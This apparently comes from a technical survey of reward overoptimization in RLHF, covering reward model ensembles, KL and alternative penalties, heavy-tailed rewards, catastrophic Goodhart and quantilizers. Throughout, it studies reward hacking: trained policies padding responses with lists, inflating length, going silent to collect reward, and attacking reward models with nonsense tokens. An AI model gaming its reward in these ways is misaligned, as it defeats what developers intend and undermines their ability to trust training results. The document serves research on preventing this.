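In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in a setup like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. The gold model, which supplied the true reward, had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies were ensembles of five much smaller models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

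The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final true reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As n grew, the true reward did not decline under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but averaging the scores eventually led to a decline when the labels were noisy.

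With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, which made performance significantly worse. Pessimism about responses that the reward models scored differently therefore let the policy move further from the reference without the decline.

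Disagreement during training suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% when the objective also penalized variance. A policy trained on the mean can get a higher reward from one model's mistake even if the others score the response correctly.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when scoring sets of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both a summarization task and a dialogue task.

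Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did best. In one summarization test with best-of-n sampling, the outputs they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. These figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. The rule for combining scores usually mattered little. Taking the mean was at or near the top, and taking the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall, although pessimistic rules did slightly better on summarization with smaller reward models.

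The ensembles failed where their members shared an error. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but this rose to roughly 50% after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

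No choice of β or sign can correct an error of this kind. If all ten members give a bad response a score of 3, the mean, the minimum, the variance formula and both versions of r̃ all equal 3. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. During training, the policy can move into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

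Better uncertainty estimates would help every rule, but it isn't clear which method provides them. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared several methods and found that the best one varied from case to case, but they did not test how the estimates affect later reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested this for one method, which calibrates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to reweight the learning signal in GRPO. It reports less reward hacking (exploitation of errors in the reward) than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

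### Whether β should also set the pessimism

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* uses the same β for the KL penalty on the policy and the penalty on the adversary for changing the reward distribution, so developers who have chosen β don't need to tune a separate λ. According to the paper, the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal, but it sets them equal for simplicity.

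One argument for tying λ to β is that it handles changes in the scale of the reward. If developers double every reward, the variance quadruples, and they must double β and halve λ to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Setting λ = 1/(2β) halves λ automatically when β doubles. So does any rule that sets the adversary's coefficient to a fixed multiple cβ, which the paper also allows. The argument therefore supports making the adversary's coefficient proportional to β, but it gives no reason to choose c = 1.

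The settings that worked for Coste and colleagues were far from the tied value. Their main results used λ = 0.5 and a KL penalty with β = 0.01, for which the tie would have required λ = 50. Under the tie, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. For the disputed response above, λ = 0.5 subtracts 2.88 from the mean and λ = 50 subtracts 288.

This counts against the tied variance formula more than the exact one. At β = 0.01 the exact pessimistic reward is −2.98, almost the lowest score, so the exact version would behave like worst-case optimization. Coste and colleagues found that worst-case optimization worked about as well as the variance penalty, though Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior. Coste and colleagues also found similar performance across a wide range of λ, so their choice of 0.5 is weak evidence for any particular value.

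A more serious objection is that the tie ignores why developers change β. They may lower it because they have collected more comparisons and trust the reward model more. But with the tie, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the disputed response's reward from −1.40 to −2.20, so the same disagreement is penalized more heavily. More data might also reduce the disagreement, but the variance already accounts for that. If developers raise β to preserve fluent or varied text, the tie would shrink the penalty for disagreement for no good reason. The tie makes sense if they lower β only to let the policy move further, since larger moves give it more opportunity to exploit errors.

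Using separate coefficients avoids these side effects and extends the distinction between choice and chance. The policy would have a choice coefficient of 1/β for its own responses and a separately set negative coefficient for uncertainty about their rewards.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward model makes training over-pessimistic and slows learning. They fine-tune the reward model to fit the preference data while scoring the policy's responses low relative to a reference policy's. Their method still limits how far the policy can move, because it chooses among sampled responses, and the KL divergence of a best-of-n policy from the one it samples from is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

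*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures how much pessimism lowers the true reward. It compares methods by their peak true reward during training, as judged by a separate reward model. Standard worst-case optimization over a set of plausible reward functions peaked at 0.79, below ordinary PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27. The paper's own method, which minimizes worst-case regret, reached 1.43. Regret is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward function. A possible error that lowered every reward equally would worsen the worst case but leave regret unchanged, because the best policy's reward would fall by the same amount.

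## Rare and extreme rewards

A reward model can score almost every response sensibly and still give an enormous reward to a few strange ones. Whether training can exploit them depends on how far a policy can raise the probability of responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

### How far a rare event can rise

Let A be any set of responses, such as those that trigger a bug in the reward model. Suppose A has probability p under the reference and q under the trained policy. Recording only whether a response belongs to A discards information, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. The policy's divergence K therefore satisfies

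K ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The sum q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) is never below −log 2, and (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. This leaves K ≥ q log(1/p) − log 2, or

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this argument to derive bounds that statisticians apply to hypothesis testing.

For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8. The bound on the policy's probability of the event is then 12% at a divergence of 1 nat and 77% at 10 nats. The exact limits, found by solving the first inequality numerically, are 9.5% and 76%. A policy 1 nat from the reference can therefore produce the event about 95,000 times as often as the reference does. Ziegler and colleagues let their happy-text model move about 10 nats from the reference.

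The limit is this loose because KL divergence averages the log-ratio over what the policy does. At q = 9.5%, the rare event has a log-ratio of 11.5 but adds only 9.5% of that to the average.

The optimal policy makes rare responses common only if they score well. Suppose a set A of responses has probability p under the reference policy, and every response in A scores R more than every response outside it. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(R/β), so A makes up half of the output when R is about β log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million event at β = 0.1, that is an advantage of 1.38 points. The probability rises abruptly around this value, from 2% at R = 1 to 99.8% at R = 2.

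Low rewards have a much weaker effect. Tilting makes low-reward responses rarer but never impossible, because exp(r/β) is positive for every finite reward. If the one-in-a-million responses score 1 point less than the others and β = 1, a billion responses will contain about 368 of them instead of 1,000. Removing them entirely would add only a millionth of a nat to the divergence. The optimal policy still keeps some because, as a probability rises from zero, the divergence at first falls steeply enough to outweigh any finite loss of reward.

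### Three reward distributions

The weight the objective gives to rare high rewards depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution under the reference policy. If that distribution is normal, an optimal policy exists for every positive β, and halving β doubles the gain in mean reward and quadruples the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Now suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean m, whose density is proportional to exp(−r/m) for r ≥ 0. Tilting gives a density proportional to exp(−r(1/m − 1/β)). If β is greater than m, this is another exponential distribution, with mean mβ/(β − m). If β is m or less, the tilted density doesn't shrink as r grows, so Z is infinite and no optimal policy exists. The results for m = 1 are as follows.

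| β | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Maximum of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.39 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.60 | 2.64 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95.4 | 4.66 |
| 1 or less | No optimum | No optimum | Infinite |

The threshold exists because each further nat of divergence from the reference adds less reward, but never less than m. When β is m or less, every nat adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, so the objective keeps rising as the policy moves away. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a general bound for rewards with tails of this type (sub-gamma tails). The gain is at most σ√(2K) + cK, where σ describes the spread, c describes the tail, and the second term grows in proportion to the divergence K.

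If rewards are heavy-tailed, E0[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β, and so is the certainty equivalent. J has no upper limit either. If we cap the reward, the identity for the maximum of J holds, and that maximum grows without limit as we raise the cap. The real reward is never lower than the capped one, so the policy that is optimal for the capped reward has at least as high a J under the real reward. An agent with the matching exponential utility would prefer a draw from such a distribution to any certain reward, however large, even if the distribution's mean were small.

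### Catastrophic Goodhart

A policy can have an enormous reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, so developers may not notice the change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference, then for any target reward and any positive divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence.

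The construction raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative frequencies within each side of the threshold the same. The mean reward rises by roughly c or more, because the added probability is about c/t and each of those rewards exceeds t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P0(r > t)), where P0 is the probability under the reference distribution. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

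Suppose P0(r > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean reward of 1.5, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

For an exponential reward with the same initial mean, raising the mean to 16.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. If the new probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/t, the mean reward grows without limit as t increases, while the divergence still approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues show that the result also applies to language models, because a policy can reweight complete responses according to their rewards alone.

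Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If true utility is light-tailed, its mean must approach the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of training disappears, though the policy may still be harmless.

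The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think maximizing J is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for true utility to rise. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy can then keep raising its reward by making its exploits more extreme. It can also give up ordinary quality to free up divergence for those exploits, which hardly lowers the reward once exploits account for most of it.

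### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence is what makes this work. The tilting weight splits into two factors,

exp((utility + error)/β) = exp(utility/β) · exp(error/β),

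so the optimal policy has the same distribution of true utility as if the reward had no error. The error only wastes divergence. In the earlier example with normal errors, where tilting raised the mean score by 2.5 and the mean true reward by 2.0, a fifth of the 2.5 nats went to the error. (The theorem takes for granted that an optimal policy exists at every small β, so the tails must be lighter than exponential.)

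Without independence, even light-tailed errors can defeat training. In a counterexample from the same paper, true utility is a standard normal variable. The error is zero unless utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses with large errors, and none of these has a utility above 1. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, mean utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but stricter selection favors the responses closest to 1.)

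El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the result depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. When the goal and the gap are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selecting on the measure still raises the goal without limit, whatever their correlation.

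In the heavy-tailed example, the goal has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. If the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x², keeping only responses with a proxy score above 100 lowers the mean of the goal to about 0.0001. About one response in 10,000 scores that high, so the resulting policy has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy. It also does much worse on the goal than the reference policy, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

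True utility might also be heavy-tailed. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, expects utility and error to have similarly heavy tails and concludes that almost any outcome is possible if the two are not independent. If they are independent, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

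Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models: Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

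Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama text, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.019 in mean reward. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1.6 of every million responses that Llama writes.

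These results are evidence against an easily reached heavy tail in these two models. They cannot rule one out, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Sampling could also miss it. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to confine a policy to a set of responses with a total probability of 1 in 22,000 under the reference model, which is too rare to find reliably with 16,000 samples.

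Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold reward decline as their policies moved away from the reference, which the theorem rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A more basic objection is that no language model's reward can be strictly heavy-tailed. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many possible responses, so one of them has the highest reward, and every certainty equivalent is finite. Kwa and colleagues accept this but count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

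Whether a bound on the reward helps depends on its size relative to β. In the example where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, suppose rewards are capped at 1,000. A policy that always earns 1,000 is 20.7 nats from the reference, so at β = 1 its J is 979. The certainty equivalent is therefore at least 979, although the reference's mean reward is 1.5. For a pass-or-fail reward of 0 or 1, however, a divergence of K nats can raise the mean by at most √(K/2), or 0.07 when K = 0.01.

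A learned reward model has no such built-in limit. As *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* points out, its last layer can output any number. Developers can clip the scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can also create errors. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if a trading agent's rewards were clipped, they would not reflect the size of extreme gains or losses.

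### References that imitate people

Even a small bounded reward can lead to bad behavior if the reference assigns that behavior too much probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference that has learned to imitate trusted people. Developers would like the trained policy to stay close to those people, but the penalty measures its distance from the imitation. If people never take some action and the imitation gives it a probability of one in a million, a policy that sometimes takes the action has infinite divergence from the people. Its divergence from the imitation can be as low as 1 nat even if it takes the action 9.5% of the time.

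A careful imitator has to leave such possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the people and gives models with longer programs less prior weight. Any of these models can be changed to predict reward-seeking actions after some event that has never happened before. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the altered model has at least 2^−Δ times the original's prior weight. Past data can't distinguish the two models because they have made identical predictions so far.

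A policy that imitates the altered models is therefore at most Δ log 2 nats from the reference, or about 0.69 nats for each of the Δ bits. That number of bits depends on how simple the reward and the triggering event are, not on how long the policy then pursues reward or what the people would have done. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

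The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model that is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference, and the researchers limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

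With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Short turns also fit more replies, and therefore more rewards, into an episode. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral was likely to continue the silence once it had begun. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but could not fully enforce it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

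Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behavior that people rarely show. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test the further claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple.

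The proposed alternative is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible model of the people, and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy close to this reference is also close to the people's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this reference.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

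Another response is to keep the reference policy and change the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α above 1, which Ito and Kashima used for control. These orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. At order 2, a policy can raise an event's probability from p under the reference to at most √(p · exp(D₂)), where D₂ is the policy's Rényi divergence from the reference. For the one-in-a-million event, this limit is 0.16% at 1 nat and 15% at 10 nats, compared with 9.5% and 76% under KL divergence.

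The change heavily penalizes the exploit in the heavy-tailed example. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy is 0.15 nats from the reference in KL divergence but 11.5 nats in Rényi divergence of order 2. At a threshold of 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats while the Rényi divergence rises to 18.4 nats.

If developers require the Rényi divergence to stay within a fixed budget, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy has the form

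π(y) ∝ π0(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

unless the budget is large enough for the policy to give only top-scoring responses. The budget determines the threshold t. Above the threshold, the weight grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Below it, the probability is exactly zero, which KL-regularized training never produces for a finite reward. With the three responses worth 0, 1 and 5, order 2 and t = 0.5, the probabilities are 0, 0.31 and 0.69. (Order 2 is closely related to a chi-squared penalty.)

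Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed budget limits the mean proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This limit does not guarantee that true utility improves.

The guarantee also disappears if developers subtract β times the divergence instead of fixing a budget. A policy that always earns more than t can have a Rényi divergence of log(1/P0(r > t)) at every order. In the example with probability 1/t³, this is 3 log t, so the reward grows faster than the penalty as t increases, and the penalized objective has no maximum for any β or α. The penalty still discourages exploits when the policy is close to the reference.

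Zhang and colleagues used the penalized version with β = 1 in their experiments. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps, with orders from 1 (the KL penalty) to 10. A reward model with half a billion parameters supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one not used in training evaluated the results. To create heavy tails, the researchers raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but with the 8th power a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

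With these altered rewards and a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders of 2 and above, that score usually rose and then leveled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead produced the same pattern.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of penalty from that of its strength. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so at the same β a higher order penalizes a given policy at least as much as a lower one. Some of the stability could come from policies stopping before they reached the region where the KL-trained policy collapsed. Comparing each order at its best β would help settle this.

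In another test, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences, including nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the score from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and leveled off, and extreme scores were less common. The test shows that an optimizer can find extreme scores in a modern reward model. But these scores came from trained policies, and the theorems concern the tail under the reference, so the test doesn't show that the reference produces extreme scores often enough for catastrophic Goodhart at a tiny divergence.

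## Other penalties and selection rules as risk attitudes

Replacing the KL divergence with another penalty also changes the attitude to risk that the objective implies. Each penalty in a large family corresponds to a utility function, and the slope of that function gives the optimal policy.

### From a penalty to a utility function

Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which a policy multiplies the reference probability of response y. An f-divergence is a penalty of the form

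D_f(π‖π0) = E0[f(w)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL divergence uses f(w) = w log w. Because w averages to one under the reference, adding a multiple of w − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, so f(w) = w log w − w + 1 works equally well. It has a slope of zero at w = 1, which simplifies what follows.

Let f*(s) be the largest value of ws − f(w) over all w ≥ 0. For any number η,

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = η + E0[w(r − η) − β f(w)] ≤ η + β E0[f*((r − η)/β)].

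The left side does not contain η, so the bound holds for whichever η makes the right side smallest. Under mild conditions the best policy reaches it:

max_π { E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) } = min_η { η + E0[u(r − η)] }, where u(x) = β f*(x/β).

The right side is an optimized certainty equivalent (OCE), which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in 1986. Their 2007 paper, *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, uses duality to connect it with f-divergences. *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) extends the identity to a much wider class of penalties and to unbounded outcomes.

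The function u acts as a utility function for rewards measured from η. Wherever u is smooth, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π0(y) · u′(r(y) − η).

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by its marginal utility. Responses that score above η become more common, and those that score below it become rarer. No response's probability can grow by a factor larger than the steepest slope of u.

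For the KL penalty, f*(s) = exp(s) − 1, so u(x) = β(exp(x/β) − 1), which is exponential utility with κ = 1/β. The minimizing η is β log E0[exp(r/β)], which is also the minimum value. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 5, η is 2.80 at β = 1, and only the response with reward 5 becomes more common.

Actuaries and banks use the same formula for losses. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) describes η as cash paid in advance and u as a penalty on the part of the loss that the cash does not cover. Because u is convex, large losses get extra weight and the institution is risk-averse. Applying the formula to rewards instead gives extra weight to large rewards, which makes the valuation risk-seeking.

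The direction of the divergence matters a great deal. *General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) lists the conjugate for the reversed penalty KL(π0‖π), which gives u(x) = −β log(1 − x/β). Its slope becomes infinite as x approaches β. If one response scores 5 points above all the others and β = 1, the optimal policy produces it at least 80% of the time, however rare it is under the reference. The penalty for moving half of the probability onto a single rare response is at most 0.69 nats, because the reference rarely samples the response whose probability changed most.

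### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared penalty uses f(w) = (w − 1)²/2. Its utility function is x + x²/(2β) when x is at least −β, and a constant −β/2 below that. As long as no reward lies more than β below the reference's mean μ, the best η is μ and the value of the objective is exactly

μ + σ²/(2β).

These are the first two terms of the series for the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by 1 + (r − μ)/β, so the weight grows linearly with the reward. At β = 1, the three responses get probabilities of 0.05, 0.44 and 0.51. The mean reward is 2.99 and the value is 1.95, compared with 4.58 and 2.80 under the KL penalty.

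At β = 0.5, the straight line would give the 0-point response a probability of −0.40. The actual optimum gives that response zero probability and the other two 0.16 and 0.84. Its value is 2.83, whereas the mean-variance formula would give 2.99.

If we ignored this limit, improving the 0-point response to 0.5 points would lower the value given by the mean-variance formula from 2.99 to 2.85, because the improvement reduces the variance. The true optimum would stay at 2.83. Černý and colleagues discuss the risk-averse counterpart, in which restricting probabilities to non-negative values turns the ordinary mean-variance criterion into one that never penalizes an improvement.

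Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared penalties on statistical grounds. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] = E0[w|e|] ≤ √(E0[w²] · E0[e²]),

and E0[w²] is 1 plus twice the chi-squared penalty. A reward model that is accurate on the reference's own responses therefore stays fairly accurate for any policy with a small chi-squared divergence.

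The KL divergence gives no such guarantee. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1,000 points and scores everything else correctly, so its mean squared error under the reference is 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference can give that response 9.5% of the time, which makes its average error 95. If the chi-squared divergence is 1 instead, the average error cannot exceed 1.73.

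In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time, and each of two untested responses once in 200 times. One untested response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward model was trained on no comparisons involving either and swaps their values. All other responses are worth 0.

With a KL penalty, a small β makes the overrated response common, while a large β leaves too many worthless responses. The best compromise, at β = 0.22, gives the safe response 83% of the time. A chi-squared penalty reaches 98% at β = 0.26. The paper also constructs a harder case in which no β works well for the KL penalty.

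The training method χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w as the reward, while χPO uses β(w + log w). The logarithm in χPO's reward comes from an added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the formula can be inverted. The number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a target policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might return.

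The guarantee assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues noted that in practice they usually come from another model. The Bradley–Terry model also makes the required number of comparisons grow exponentially with the range of the true rewards, as it does for every such guarantee.

Replacing the KL divergence with another penalty can also break the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble preserves their order. Every OCE rises by c when all rewards rise by c, so none depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Outside the linear and exponential cases, however, OCEs get this property by shifting η with the rewards, and they violate the mixing rule.

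For example, under a chi-squared penalty with β = 1, a task on which the reference earns 0 or 1 with equal probability is worth 0.625, more than a task on which it always earns 0.6. If half of the reference's responses on each task instead fail for an unrelated reason and earn −1, the first task is worth 0.094 and the second 0.120, so the order reverses. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that among OCEs with a nondecreasing u, only the exponential ones and the mean always preserve the order. Backward planning depends on this same order preservation, so a chi-squared penalty on whole responses does not break down into the simple token-by-token recursion that the KL penalty allows.

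### Caps on probability ratios

Instead of charging for divergence, developers could forbid the policy from making any response more than 1/q times as common as it is under the reference. In the general formula, f is zero up to w = 1/q and infinite beyond it. The utility function is then zero for rewards below η and rises with slope 1/q above it, which gives

max E_π[r] = min_η { η + (1/q) E0[max(r − η, 0)] }.

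This is upper-tail CVaR, the average reward over the best fraction q of the reference's responses. The valuation ignores all other responses and is risk-neutral within that fraction.

To reach this value, a policy samples at random from the best fraction q of the reference's responses. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this rule as a safer alternative to maximization and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula for when several responses tie at the threshold, which divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the reference. With q = 0.2, the 5-point response makes up half of the best fifth and 1-point responses make up the rest, so the probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and the mean reward is 3.

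Taylor's main result concerns costs that the reward leaves out. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's, and no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected reward. Both parts follow from the cap. If no response becomes more than 1/q times as common, any non-negative expected cost grows by at most that factor. Conversely, a strategy that exceeded the cap on one response would break the guarantee for a cost that falls only on that response.

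The guarantee is useful only if the reference seldom incurs the hidden cost. *When to use quantilization* justifies this assumption by supposing that people who write a reward function may overlook some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Taylor's reference could be a model of how likely a person is to take each action. A quantilizer built on this model would also be at most 1/q times as likely as a person to delegate its task to a maximizer.

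The factor applies to each decision, so it compounds over a sequence. Ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 10 billion. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extreme utilities. Applying the rule once to the whole sequence would keep the factor at 10 but require ranking complete plans.

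The cap also limits rare successes as much as rare exploits. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limits on the amount of optimization are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. That objection is strongest when the reference is weak, since a capable reference may have plenty of good responses in its best tenth.

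### A fixed KL budget

Holding the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, amounts in idealized form to maximizing mean reward among all policies within K nats of the reference. The value of this rule is

max { E_π[r] : KL(π‖π0) ≤ K } = min_{β>0} { βK + β log E0[exp(r/β)] }.

This quantity is known in finance as the entropic value at risk, here in its risk-seeking form. The optimal policy is still an exponentially tilted reference policy, but the rewards determine β and therefore the risk coefficient.

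With K = log 5, or 1.61 nats, the solution in the example is β = 1.10. The policy gives the 5-point response 86% of the time and has a mean reward of 4.40. A cap of 5 on the probability ratio also keeps the divergence within log 5 nats, but the quantilizer's mean reward is only 3. Every policy that satisfies the cap also satisfies the KL budget, so the entropic value at risk is never below the corresponding upper-tail CVaR.

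If the best response scored 50 instead of 5, β would rise to about 12 and the policy would still give that response 86% of the time. With β fixed at 1.10, the policy would almost always give it. If all three rewards were a hundred times smaller, β would fall to 0.011 and the policy would not change. A separate budget for every prompt can therefore let trivial differences in reward, including noise, affect the policy as much as large ones. The problem is smaller if developers set one budget for the average over prompts, because a single β then applies to every prompt.

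No f-divergence penalty with a fixed coefficient gives the entropic value at risk, because every such penalty gives an optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) with a nondecreasing utility u. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that if such an OCE doubles whenever all outcomes double, it is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. The entropic value at risk also doubles, but it is not such an average.

### Best-of-n sampling

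Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, involves no training and no explicit penalty, yet it also implies an attitude to risk.

If F(x) is the probability that one response scores at most x, the probability that all n do is F(x)ⁿ. For rewards r₁ < r₂ < … with cumulative probabilities F₁, F₂, … (and F₀ = 0), the expected reward is

Σᵢ rᵢ · (Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ).

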